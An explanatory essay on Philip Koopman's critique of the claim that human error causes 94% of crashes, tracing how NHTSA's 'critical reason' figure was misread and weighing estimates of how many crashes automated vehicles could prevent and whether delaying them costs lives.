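# Philip Koopman's critique of the claim that human error causes 94% of crashes

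## What the 94% figure measures and how it came to be misquoted

Automated vehicles (AVs) drive themselves, without a human having to supervise or take over. Their promoters have long argued that AVs will prevent most road crashes because human error causes 94% of them. Philip Koopman, an AV safety engineer, argues that the 94% figure does not show that AVs will be safer than human drivers, and that nobody has shown that delaying their deployment leads to more deaths. He also argues that companies should claim only the safety benefits that their own crash data support.

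Koopman has objected to the 94% figure since at least November 2018, when he wrote after a panel for automotive suppliers that the number "doesn't mean what you think it means" (Koopman, 2018). In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, he told a House subcommittee that he worked in industry before becoming a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, where he began working on self-driving cars with the NavLab project in the mid-1990s (Koopman, 2023). He is the primary author of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, and a speaker's biography, GBH's *Philip Koopman*, lists him as faculty emeritus.

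### What the survey recorded

The 94% figure comes from the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, ran from 2005 to 2007. Congress had asked for the survey, mainly so that engineers could develop and evaluate features that help a human driver, such as electronic stability control and lane-departure warnings. According to NHTSA's report to Congress, *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), researchers listened to police and ambulance radio and drove to crashes, hoping to arrive before the police cleared the scene and before the people involved had time to rethink their accounts. They interviewed drivers and witnesses, inspected the vehicles and the road, and filled in at least 600 data fields per crash.

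The survey covered a crash only if it happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, dispatchers sent an ambulance, the police were still there when the researcher arrived, and at least one of the first three vehicles was a light passenger vehicle that needed a tow because of damage. NHTSA based its estimates on 5,471 such crashes from July 2005 to December 2007. It gave more weight to crashes that were less likely to be sampled, so that the 5,471 cases represented an estimated 2,189,166 crashes nationwide, or about 400 each on average. Of the drivers, 0.8% died and 48% had no injury.

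The researchers described each crash as a chain of events. They worked back from the first impact to identify the *critical pre-crash event*, the action or event that made the collision unavoidable given reasonable driving skill. Examples include running off the edge of the road and turning across an intersection. They then recorded the *critical reason*, the immediate reason for that event, which is often the last failure in the chain. They normally assigned one critical reason per crash and attributed it to a driver, a vehicle or the environment (the road and the weather). They separately listed *associated factors*, which were other things that might have made a crash more likely, such as fatigue, worn tires or a wet surface. A crash could have many associated factors, but the researchers did not judge whether any of them had contributed.

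The 94% figure counts only critical reasons, the last failures before each crash, and leaves out associated factors. Drivers are bound to do badly in such a count. Daniel Blower of the University of Michigan, an expert on the truck-crash study on which this one was modeled, explained why to the writer Dan Albert, whose 2019 book supplied the text of Popular Science's *Driverless car proponents love this stat. Too bad it’s a wreck*. Blower wrote that in the system of vehicle, driver and environment, the driver is "the last thing that can do anything to avoid the crash". A badly designed intersection can be dangerous for years while thousands of drivers compensate for it every day. If one driver fails to compensate and crashes, that failure becomes the critical reason.

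NHTSA published the 94% figure in a two-page memo by the statistician Santokh Singh, *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015). Investigators had assigned the critical reason to a driver in 94% of crashes (plus or minus 2.2 points), to a vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%, and the reason was unknown in the remaining 2%. Singh warned in italics that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", nor as an assignment of fault, and repeated versions of this warning in the discussions of drivers, vehicles and environment. He also acknowledged that the researchers had not inspected the vehicles in detail. They had inferred vehicle faults mostly from what was visible on the outside, so the few they recorded were problems with parts such as tires and brakes. The 2% for vehicles may therefore be too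 low, by an amount that can't be determined from the survey.

A case in the 2008 report shows how the researchers assigned a critical reason to a crash. A woman in a 1997 Isuzu pickup was trying to pass a minivan in heavy rain on a curving urban highway, where four lanes narrowed to three and a downhill grade changed to a steep uphill one. She downshifted, accelerated and felt the rear end "slip". The pickup spun into a concrete barrier and bounced back into the minivan. Its two rear tires had 1/32 of an inch of tread left. The researchers listed the tires, the rain and the wet road as associated factors, but recorded the critical reason as a driver decision error, driving too fast for conditions. NHTSA used this case to illustrate *vehicle deficiency*, yet in the statistics it counts toward the 94% attributed to drivers.

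In the other case, a 63-year-old woman driving home from work in a Ford Mustang entered an intersection and hit a Honda that had the right of way. Leaves and branches completely covered her stop sign, and she insisted that she had looked for a sign or signal and seen none. The researchers noted that she did not know the route well and was thinking about an appointment, so they could have coded a driver error here too, but they attributed the crash to the sign and recorded it as a roadway failure. Only five of the 5,471 crashes received a code for signs or signals. It is hard to see what principle makes the leaves the critical reason for this crash but the bald tires only a background factor in the other, and NHTSA itself acknowledged that the choice of a critical reason "can be subjective".

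### How "critical reason" turned into "cause"

NHTSA's staff once handled the distinction with some care. In *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, a 2013 post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith traced an earlier form of the claim, in which agency officials called human error "the critical reason for 93% of crashes". Several of them told Smith that they deliberately avoided any reference to causation. The 93% figure is not in the 2008 report, but Smith pointed out that it can be calculated from the report's totals. The totals in the 2015 memo come to 93.5%, which Singh gave as 94%. The difference is well within the margin of error. Smith also noticed that even the officials' careful wording mistakenly treated "driver error" and "human error" as the same thing.

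After 2015, officials stopped describing the figure carefully, and the claim grew in steps. These are easiest to follow in logical order, though officials did not take them in that order.

The first change was to replace "reason" with "cause". Elaine Chao, then Secretary of Transportation, told Fox Business Network in January 2018 that "94 percent of accidents occur because of human error". *The 94% Error*, a 2020 Streetsblog USA article, lists this among many other examples. AASHTO, the association of state transportation departments, wrote on Facebook in December 2019 that 94% of crashes "are caused by human error", citing NHTSA. By then NHTSA was making the same change. Jack Danielson, speaking for the agency at a House hearing in July 2017, said that more than 90% of serious crashes "are due to human choice and error". He also added the word "serious", although nearly half the drivers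 in the survey were unhurt. The agency's web page on AVs presented the 94% version as a "critical and tragic fact". The misreading also appeared outside discussions of AVs. In 2021 a Maine resident argued against vehicle safety inspections by telling state legislators that drivers cause 94% of accidents and mechanical failure only 2%, and sent them a copy of the NHTSA memo, which included the paragraph on the missing inspections.

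Less than a year later, the claim had shifted to fatal crashes. Kilcarr (2016), in *The 94% number*, reported from the Washington Auto Show that Mark Rosekind, then the head of NHTSA, had named a "human mistake" as the "critical factor" in 94% of *fatal* crashes. Chao repeated the fatal version in the department's AV policy document, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, and Patrick McKenna, the president of AASHTO, gave the Senate banking committee a version with "over 90 percent" in February 2020. The survey cannot support any of these statements. Only 0.8% of the drivers in its sample died, and it was not designed to determine whether drivers are responsible for a larger or smaller share of fatal crashes than of others.

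In Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Driving*, Koopman gives the department's original finding as human error being "a factor in 94 percent of all fatal crashes", and objects only when people change "a factor in" to "due to". His version is already a misquotation, because "all fatal crashes" misdescribes the crashes the survey covered. His point about causation still holds, since it applies equally to those crashes.

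The last step is to claim that automation will prevent the crashes blamed on human drivers. Rosekind made this claim cautiously in the same January 2016 talk, saying that technology could one day help avoid "the vast majority of fatal crashes". Drive Ohio, the mobility office of Ohio's transportation department, was less cautious, writing in a 2020 annual report that once AVs arrive "the factor of human error can then be omitted", and that this factor leads to 94% of serious crashes. In an undated release, *New Report*, the Governors Highway Safety Association, a body of state safety offices, predicts that AVs will reduce crashes "enormously" and cites the 94% figure as the reason. Albert quotes a *Forbes* profile of the founder of the AV company Cruise, according to which he was motivated partly because 33,000 Americans a year die in crashes, "90% of the time because of human error".

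These people cited the 94% figure alongside a promise about AVs and left the audience to infer that AVs will eliminate 94% of crashes. None of them wrote that directly. In the Fraunhofer article, Koopman calculates that AVs would be "almost 20 times safer" (strictly, about 17 times) if only the other 6% of crashes remained. He thinks the achievable gain is far smaller.

### The critics, and what NHTSA changed

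The claim had earlier and more visible critics than Koopman. Smith wrote in 2013 that a discussion of automation could well start with the human-error claim but shouldn't end there, since automation "shifts some error from driver to designer". But his post also contains the best evidence for the claim, a list of older studies that did try to establish causes and found similar numbers. The most thorough of them, the Tri-Level Study of 1979, found human error to be a definite or probable cause in 90 to 93% of the crashes it examined. NHTSA considers that study outdated, and it covered only a small part of Indiana. Still, its finding makes "human error contributes to most crashes" a respectable claim with support outside the 2005–2007 survey. Vice went too far when it told its readers in January 2022 that the 94% statistic was "made up", because the count is real, but critics can fairly object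 to reading it as a share of crashes with a single, human cause.

Streetsblog made roughly that argument in 2020. Its writer accepted that human error is usually the last link in the chain of events, but asked readers to imagine a driver who turns too fast at a badly lit intersection, in a tall pickup, and kills someone in the crosswalk. The critical reason would be failure to yield. But engineers had designed the corner for fast turns, and redesigning it might save the pedestrian even if the driver made the same mistake. Some officials defended themselves when Streetsblog confronted them. Iowa's director of traffic and safety said his department was just "generalizing the results from this study", and McKenna said he did not mean to assign fault.

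Zipper (2021) made the case to readers of *The Atlantic* in *The Deadly Myth That Human Error Causes Most Car Crashes*. He argues that blaming road users lets carmakers sell ever heavier vehicles and lets traffic engineers escape scrutiny for dangerous streets. He contrasts the United States, where road deaths rose by more than 10% over a decade, with the European Union, where they fell by 36% and regulators pay more attention to vehicle and road design. The comparison is consistent with his argument but doesn't prove it, because the two places differ in many other ways.

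Jennifer Homendy was the critic who got results. She chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates transport disasters and makes recommendations to regulators such as NHTSA. In October 2021 she tweeted "Stop with the 94%!" with a link to a Streetsblog article. On January 18, 2022 she told the Associated Press that the figure was "dangerous" and that the Transportation Department should stop using it, according to the wire report in TTNews' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. Her complaint was mostly about responsibility. She said the figure led the public to conclude that nothing could be done and relieved everyone except the driver of responsibility. She also blamed NHTSA's web page for the figure's popularity in the AV industry. Once the number was on the page, she said in Streetsblog USA's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’*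 (2022), "all of the AV people were using it" to argue that their car would fix the problem.

NHTSA replied that it would soon update the wording on its website, and Streetsblog reported that it had quietly removed the figure within days. The department's new road safety strategy, published that same month, used softer wording. According to techyes' early 2022 news report *Congress autonomous vehicle hearing av start legislation*, the strategy said that the overwhelming majority of serious and fatal crashes include "at least one human behavioral issue as a contributing factor". This wording, which gives no percentage and allows for other contributing factors, is much closer to what the older research found.

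Koopman told Congress in 2023 that Homendy had "refuted" the 94% claim, but that word is too strong. When Streetsblog asked her for the right percentage, she gave no figure and said only that some of the problem was decisions by road users "but it ain't 94 percent". Singh's memo is a better authority against the misquotation because it had ruled out that reading in advance.

### The claim in 2025 and 2026

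By early 2022, AV operators rarely used the number any more, according to the same techyes report, and their recent statements to Congress mostly make the argument without it. Jeff Farrah (2025), head of the industry's trade association, told a House subcommittee in June 2025 that AVs would help reduce crashes and deaths significantly "by removing opportunities for human error" (*Testimony of Jeff Farrah*). Senator Ted Cruz opened a February 2026 hearing on AVs by saying that the "vast majority" of crashes "are from human error". His prepared remarks (Senate Commerce Committee, *Chairman Cruz*) contain no percentage.

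The percentage reappeared anyway. Machine Herald (2026), a news site whose byline for the story names an AI model, reported that Cruz blamed human error for "approximately 94%" of crashes. At the same hearing, Tesla vice president Lars Moravy made the argument in its current form. Highways News' *Waymo and Tesla defend AV safety record as US Congress examines standards* quotes him as saying that an autonomous driver "doesn't sleep, doesn't blink and doesn't get tired".

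## Why the figure does not show that automated vehicles will be safer

Written out, the inference from the 94% figure to the promise about AVs is:

1. Drivers make an error in 94% of crashes.
2. AVs will not make those errors.
3. AVs will not add errors of their own.
4. Therefore AVs will prevent about 94% of crashes.

Koopman disputes every premise. He made most of his argument in June 2018, some months before the suppliers' panel, and returned to it in a 2021 list of industry myths and in the Fraunhofer article.

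The inference also depends on the unstated assumptions that the crash would not have happened without the driver's error and that every vehicle on the road is an AV. The second assumption matters because 69% of the crashes in NHTSA's survey involved two or more vehicles. If an AV replaces one of two drivers and the other driver runs a red light, the crash may still happen.

### Do drivers err in 94% of crashes?

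Koopman argues that the survey attributed to drivers many crashes that they merely failed to avoid. In the Fraunhofer article, he says that in some cases something else goes wrong, the driver fails to rescue the situation, and "the driver's imperfection is counted in that 94 percent". He put it more broadly in 2021. According to Critical Link's *Autonomous Vehicles*, a company blog post that summarizes his list, he took the original finding to be that 94% of the time a human driver "might have helped avoid a bad outcome".

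The survey's rules partly support this reading. Koopman relies on the survey's definition of the critical pre-crash event, which allows for reasonable driving skill. If a car starts to slide on a wet road and a competent driver would have recovered, the slide is not yet the critical event, because the crash was still avoidable. The researcher then has to explain why this driver didn't recover, and the explanation will usually be something about the driver.

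The pickup with the bald tires may be a case of this kind. Headlight glare played a similar part in another of NHTSA's examples. It obscured a driver's view of an oncoming Honda at night, and she turned left across its path. The researchers listed the glare as an associated factor and recorded the critical reason as her misjudgment of the gap or the Honda's speed. In 24 other crashes, they recorded glare as the critical reason.

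But in NHTSA's two-vehicle examples, the researchers assigned the critical reason to the vehicle that created the danger, not to any driver who could have prevented the crash. In one, a woman in a Toyota turned left while a truck blocked her view, and a Subaru hit her. The researchers assigned the critical reason to her, for turning with an obstructed view, and none to the Subaru's driver, who said he had no time to react. The driver who hit the Honda at the hidden stop sign could perhaps have avoided the crash by slowing down at an intersection she didn't know well. Koopman's 2021 wording would put that crash in the 94%, but the researchers assigned it to the road.

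NHTSA did not count how many of the crashes it assigned to drivers involved a driver failing to avert a danger that something else had created. The categories that look most like this are overcompensation, poor directional control, and panic or freezing. Together they account for about 10% of the crashes assigned to drivers, and some of those drivers may have caused the skid they failed to correct. Most of the other named categories, such as distraction, speeding and falling asleep, describe drivers who created the danger themselves. Koopman is right that the method tends to assign crashes to the driver, but the published tables don't support his claim that drivers failed to avert dangers they hadn't created "many other times".

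Koopman also doubts the count because, he argues, investigators tend to blame the driver for a computer fault they can't reproduce unless they have strong evidence otherwise. This fits with Singh's admission that the researchers had mostly looked at the outside of the vehicles, although that doesn't show how many such faults they missed.

### Would a computer avoid the same errors?

Koopman's better argument concerns the kinds of error that drivers made, which NHTSA broke down in 2008. The percentages below are shares of the crashes that researchers assigned to a driver (5,096 of the 5,471).

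| Type of error | Share | Largest categories |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 40.6% | Inadequate surveillance 20.3%, internal distraction 10.7% |
| Decision | 34.1% | Too fast for conditions 8.4%, other or unknown 6.2%, too fast for curve 4.9% |
| Performance | 10.3% | Overcompensation 4.9%, poor directional control 4.7% |
| Nonperformance | 7.1% | Asleep 3.2%, heart attack or other physical impairment 2.4% |
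| Other or unknown driver error | 7.9% | |

The largest single category, inadequate surveillance, covers drivers who failed to look and drivers who looked but did not see. An automated vehicle with sensors pointing in every direction can still fail in the second way, because its software has to identify what they detect. The software may misidentify an object or encounter a situation unlike any its developers prepared it for.

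Koopman adds four categories that might also include mistakes an AV could make: false assumptions about what another road user will do (4.5%), and other or unknown recognition errors (2.5%), decision errors (6.2%) and driver errors (7.9%). These come to about 21% of driver-assigned crashes. Adding inadequate surveillance brings the total to about 41%, or 39% of all crashes in the survey.

An Uber test vehicle made several such mistakes in succession in March 2018, when it killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, describes the crash in *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020). The automated system at first struggled to identify Herzberg at the side of the road, then failed to predict that she would cross, and finally failed to make the right maneuver to avoid her.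 If a human driver had made the same mistakes, a survey researcher could have described them with the existing codes for recognition, decision and performance errors.

The 41% is not an estimate of how often AVs would fail. Some of those drivers never looked, a failing that working sensors remove, and NHTSA's table doesn't separate them from the drivers who looked and missed something. The "unknown" errors could be anything. But Koopman also leaves out misjudged gaps and speeds (3.2%), which software can get wrong too.

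Drunk driving, the error that AVs most obviously remove, is not a category in the table. The researchers documented blood alcohol separately, so a drunk driver who failed to notice a car could appear under inadequate surveillance. Koopman goes too far when he contrasts that category with drunk driving, because the table does not show how many drivers in the category had been drinking.

### Errors that AVs would add

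Koopman expects AVs to cause some crashes through mistakes of judgment. Robots won't drive drunk, he writes in the Fraunhofer article, "but they lack common sense". Any new crashes must be subtracted from the ones that AVs prevent. If AVs prevented 94 of every 100 current crashes but caused 50 new ones, crashes would fall by 44%.

The survey can't show how many new crashes AVs would cause, because it covered ordinary cars with human drivers. It also recorded only the occasions when drivers failed, so it left out those who coped every day with the badly designed intersection in Blower's example. An AV that coped less well would crash where those drivers did not. Koopman therefore asks whether AVs can compensate for problems on the road as well as people do while also making fewer mistakes.

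Koopman doesn't deny that removing bad drivers would help. Shetty, Tavafoghi and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, take much the same position in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Deployment*. They think widespread use of AVs will probably eliminate the many crashes caused by impaired, distracted or reckless drivers, but they find it unclear whether AVs could avoid many of the crashes for which no driver is directly responsible.

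### Koopman's estimate of two to three times

In June 2018 Koopman roughly estimated what AVs might achieve if they drove as well as a sober, well-behaved person. He used the federal count of 37,461 road deaths in 2016, of which 10,497 involved alcohol-impaired driving, 10,111 speeding, 3,450 distraction and 803 drowsiness.

These groups overlap. If a drunk driver speeds and kills someone, the death counts in both the alcohol and the speeding totals, so adding the totals overstates how many deaths would be prevented. The table shows the result with no overlap, which is the largest possible improvement.

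| Deaths removed | Deaths left | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol-impaired | 26,964 | 1.4 times fewer |
| Alcohol-impaired and speeding-related | At least 16,853 | At most 2.2 times fewer |
| All four groups | At least 12,600 | At most 3 times fewer |
| 94% of all deaths | 2,248 | About 17 times fewer |

Koopman concluded that a twofold or threefold improvement was more realistic than a 20-fold one. Even that is slightly generous by his own data. A threefold improvement requires that no death belongs to two groups, such as speeding and alcohol. If every speeding death also involved alcohol, removing both groups would give only a 1.4-fold improvement. He also wrote that removing impaired drivers would raise the distance between deaths from the usual figure of 100 million miles to about 200 million. Removing the alcohol-impaired deaths alone would raise it to about 139 million, so reaching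 200 million would also require removing most of the speeding deaths.

Pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles accounted for 7,079 deaths in the 2016 count, almost a fifth of the total, and Koopman considered them especially hard for automated vehicles to detect and avoid. Another 10,428 people died without wearing a seat belt. He doubted that automation would lead more people to wear one, though he conceded that belts would matter less if crashes became rare.

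Some evidence Koopman added later points to a larger gain. In a 2016 study that monitored drivers before they crashed, the driver was not distracted or impaired and made no error in 12.3% of crashes, and made an error without being distracted or impaired in another 16.5%. He thought AVs might also have trouble avoiding these crashes. But they add up to less than 29% of the total, so if AVs prevented all the rest, crashes would fall by a factor of about 3.5. That would require distraction or impairment to have been decisive in each of the prevented crashes, and its presence doesn't establish that.

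The twofold to threefold figure was an estimate of what AVs might realistically achieve in the near term. Koopman hoped that AVs would improve beyond it, and said he was not proposing it as an acceptable safety target.

### Two attempts to rework the survey

In July 2018 Koopman added to his critique a 2014 study by a task force of the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for actuaries in property and accident insurance. The task force re-examined the crash causation survey and concluded that AVs could address "up to 51% of accidents" rather than 93% (Woods, 2014, *Restating the National Highway Transportation Safety Administration's National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation*). The other 49% had a technological, infrastructural or behavioral factor that could have limited or eliminated an AV's ability to prevent the crash (Niswander, *CAS Research Report Questions Frequently Cited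 Automated Vehicle Statistic*).

Koopman took this as a sign that AVs might eliminate about half of crashes, but some of the limiting factors don't apply to a vehicle that needs no driver. Bugbee (2014), in *Automated Vehicle Task Force*, divides them into technology issues and driver-behavior issues, and lists "Remove driver" as the way to minimize the driver issues, which robotaxis already do. Other remedies on the list, such as regular maintenance and keeping AVs to suitable locations, are also within an operator's control. A factor that could have reduced an AV's effectiveness would not necessarily have kept it from preventing the crash. The 51% is therefore not a firm upper limit. It is also not a forecast, because the task force expected automation to bring new risks.

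IIHS reworked the same survey in 2020. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, sorted the driver-related factors in more than 5,000 crashes into five categories:

- *Sensing and perceiving*: distraction, poor visibility, or recognizing a hazard too late.
- *Predicting*: misjudging a gap, another vehicle's speed, or what another road user would do.
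- *Planning and deciding*: driving too fast or too slow for the conditions, driving aggressively, or following too closely.
- *Execution and performance*: making the wrong evasive maneuver, overcompensating, or otherwise losing control.
- *Incapacitation*: alcohol or drugs, a medical problem, or falling asleep.

IIHS researchers then imagined that every vehicle on the road was self-driving. They assumed that AVs would prevent a crash if perception errors were the only driver errors in it, or if a driver was incapacitated. Perception errors alone accounted for 23% of crashes and incapacitation for 10%, so AVs would prevent about a third. IIHS noted that even this gain depended on flawless sensors and systems that never failed. The other two-thirds of crashes could still happen unless developers deliberately programmed AVs to avoid the other kinds of error.

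This result was conditional, but reporters treated it as a prediction. Axios' *Between the lines on a recent self-driving car study* said IIHS had concluded that AVs "will prevent about 34% of accidents", the figure in the first release.

### The industry's reply

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition of AV companies and advocacy groups, objected to the study on the day IIHS published it. PAVE argued that developers can program AVs never to speed or break traffic laws, and that those behaviors caused 38% of crashes according to the study. Adding this to the 34% gives 72%, which PAVE (2020) called "far closer to the technology's real potential". PAVE also described the 34% as a share of road deaths, though it was a share of crashes.

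The two figures differ because IIHS and PAVE make different assumptions about how AVs will drive. IIHS gets one-third by assuming that AVs will take the same risks as people do, perhaps because riders want to arrive sooner. PAVE gets 72% by assuming that they won't. Automotive Fleet's *Industry Group Disputes IIHS Study on Life-Saving Potential of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) quotes PAVE's longer blog post, which says that "no AV developer has even hinted" at letting riders trade safety for speed. IIHS accepts that careful programming could prevent more crashes, so the two groups disagree about what companies will do rather than about the crash data.

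PAVE's assumption about speeding seems reasonable for a company that owns its vehicles and is responsible for their crashes, but PAVE counts too many crashes as preventable. IIHS counted a crash involving a perception error as preventable only if it involved no other kind of driver error. PAVE counted every crash that involved speeding or law-breaking, even if the driver also misjudged a gap or lost control. In *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*, Mueller (2022) reports speeding as a factor in 23% of crashes and illegal maneuvers in 15%. These add up to PAVE's 38%, but Mueller warns that a crash may involve more than one such factor, so the sum may count some crashes twice.

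Obeying the law is also not enough to prevent every crash that researchers put down to speed. Mueller describes a 1993 Toyota Camry going downhill around a wet curve at close to the 40 mph limit. It hydroplaned on standing water, crossed the opposite lane and hit a utility pole. The researchers listed "too fast for conditions" as an associated factor, so an AV would have had to choose a speed well below the limit. (Its rear tires had no tread left, and here the researchers did assign the critical reason to the vehicle, unlike in the case of the pickup.)

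The one-third figure is too low. It leaves out crashes that AVs might avoid by predicting better or reacting faster than people, and crashes they might avoid by seeing a hazard early if the driver also made another kind of mistake. *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study's Low Estimate of Crash Prevention* (Bellon, 2020) reported that PAVE called any estimate of avoided crashes "fundamentally speculative", a description that applies to both PAVE's own 72% and IIHS's one-third.

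### Whether AVs are in fact safer

Koopman objects to using a count of human failures as evidence about machines that the survey didn't cover. That flaw doesn't mean that AVs are dangerous, or even that they will prevent fewer than 94% of crashes, and he doesn't claim that it does. In the Fraunhofer article, he writes that AVs will "potentially be better" but that nobody knows how it will turn out.

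The same limit applies to his own estimate and to the figures from the actuaries, IIHS and PAVE, which all start from crashes involving human drivers. Evidence of AVs' safety has to come from their own crashes per mile. A good deal of this evidence was available by July 2026. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reported that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

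## Does delaying automated vehicles cost lives?

If automated vehicles (AVs) crash less often than people do, a rule that keeps them off the road for a year lets people die in crashes that AVs would have avoided. Nobody can identify those victims, but their deaths matter as much as the ones a robotaxi causes. AVs may also improve with experience, so a late start could leave them less safe for years afterwards. *Debunking AV Industry Positions* (2021), a list of industry myths on Koopman's blog, Safe Autonomy, includes this argument as "Delaying deployment of AVs is tantamount to killing people".

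### Three claims about delay

Anthony Levandowski, who headed driverless-car projects at Google and Uber, told the *New Yorker* that "every year that we delay this, more people die", according to *Popular Science*. Brad Ideas' *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* estimates that delaying very safe automated vehicles by one year would lead to 10,000 to 20,000 more deaths.

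By 2025, writers could cite Waymo's crash record instead of a forecast. The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one* calculated that autumn that an 80% cut in US traffic deaths would save more than 31,000 lives a year, and urged city councils not to ban AVs. In the *New York Times* in December, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin compared AVs to a treatment so effective that doctors end the trial early. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes Slotkin's conclusion that there is a "public health imperative" to expand their use quickly. The argument was still common in 2026, when The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* described it as the "moral arithmetic" of robotaxi enthusiasts.

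Proponents make three claims, which need different evidence:

- *Delay costs lives now.* This is true if today's AVs are safer than the drivers they would replace. Slotkin and The Argument rely on it.
- *Delay costs lives later.* AVs improve by driving on public roads, so keeping them off slows the improvement. Caleb Watney and Marc Scribner argued this in Techdirt's *Slowing Down Driverless Cars Would Be A Fatal Mistake* (2018), against a proposal to confine AVs to private tracks until they proved safer than people.
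- *Critics of AVs are responsible for deaths.* Elon Musk told reporters that if a negative article dissuades people from using an autonomous vehicle, "you're killing people". Slashdot's *Anyone Rooting Against Self-driving Cars is Cheering For Tens of Thousands* repeats a similar accusation from a 2024 headline.

Musk's accusation is the weakest of these. He was responding to bad publicity about a death involving Tesla's Autopilot, which is not an AV because a human driver has to supervise it. Even for a real AV, the accusation holds only if the vehicle is safer than the driver it would replace, because a critic who discourages people from using a more dangerous vehicle saves lives.

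### The RAND study

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institution, make the main quantitative case that delay costs lives. They compared allowing AVs on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

Their model doesn't forecast anything. As Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain, users choose how safe AVs are at first, how fast they improve and how quickly they spread. Users also choose how much extra travel AVs cause, how the safety of ordinary cars changes, and how far owners can upgrade AVs already on the road. The model then calculates the deaths each year with and without AVs. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the 500 scenarios that they examined:

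| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first sale | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% safer by 2035 | |
| AVs reach 80% of US miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early introduction saves 520,000 more lives, mostly because it starts replacing human drivers 20 years sooner. Faster learning contributes little, because the early AVs become nearly perfect only five years before the late ones go on sale.

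The other scenarios supported the same conclusion. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that the 10% policy could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. Waiting never led to fewer deaths in the long term. It led to about the same number only when AVs improved quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

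But even the most permissive of these policies would allow only AVs that are already 10% safer than the average driver, so the study supports releasing AVs that are modestly safer than people, but not AVs whose safety is unknown. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

Confirming a 10% improvement from deaths alone would take roughly 33 billion miles of driving. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would kill about 400 people over that distance, and AVs that were 10% safer would kill about 360. Chance could easily move either number by about 20 (the square root of 400), so a difference of 40 is only just large enough to distinguish from luck. Waymo had driven about 127 million miles by the start of 2026, according to Zipper's *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026). Injuries are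 more common than deaths, so a change in the injury rate could be detected sooner, but the death rate may not fall by the same proportion.

Kalra didn't recommend the 10% threshold outright either. She worried that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and thought the right threshold was "probably somewhere in between" just better than the average human driver and nearly perfect. When RAND published the study, her spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report.

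### An invented example

Suppose that a fleet of AVs is ready to drive one billion miles a year, and that each of those miles would replace a mile of human driving in similar conditions. The fleet is invented, but the human death rate in the example, 1.2 per 100 million miles, is close to the US rate of 1.19 for 2024 that Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* cites. The number of lives that a year's delay costs is then:

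miles driven × (human death rate − AV death rate)

| Safety of the AVs | Deaths with human drivers | Deaths with AVs | Effect of a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% safer | 12 | 6 | Costs 6 lives |
| Equally safe | 12 | 12 | None |
| 50% more dangerous | 12 | 18 | Saves 6 lives |

Whether delaying automated vehicles (AVs) causes or prevents deaths depends on their death rate, which is disputed, and on any extra driving they lead to. Zipper calculates that if AVs were 20% safer but increased total driving by 30%, crashes would rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04).

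Even in the favorable case, the delay would lead to six more deaths, far fewer than the 31,000 in The Argument, because a billion miles is only about 0.03% of US driving. Proponents can reply that a delay today would postpone every later stage of AV adoption by a year. Each year, AVs would then save only as many lives as they would have saved the year before without the delay. The total loss by some future date would equal the number of lives AVs would have saved in the final year without the delay, which could be tens of thousands if they would have been doing most of the driving by then.

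That reply works only if a lack of permission is holding AVs back. Second Thoughts' *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This*, an autumn 2025 essay in favor of rapid deployment, lists other obstacles. Waymo was still testing its cars in snow and on highways, it had to map each new city, its equipment was expensive, and the depots and chargers for millions of robotaxis did not exist. If a city refuses a permit for a year, it may delay the national spread of AVs by much less than a year.

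Some critics object that governments have more options than deploying AVs quickly or delaying them. Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) compares the industry's case to the trolley problem, in which diverting a trolley kills one person and saves five. Zipper suggests devices that stop drivers from speeding, roundabouts and better transit, many of them cheaper and quicker than replacing human drivers. He accepts that governments can pursue many of these measures alongside AVs, so they don't make a delay harmless.

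### Koopman's replies

In the Fraunhofer article, Koopman first replies that the argument weighs present harm against "only the hope of future benefit". He saw no proof that AVs based on current technology would ever be safer than human drivers in terms of severe injuries and deaths, and companies kept missing their own target dates. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) ask how much to discount the future benefit, since it comes later and may not come at all.

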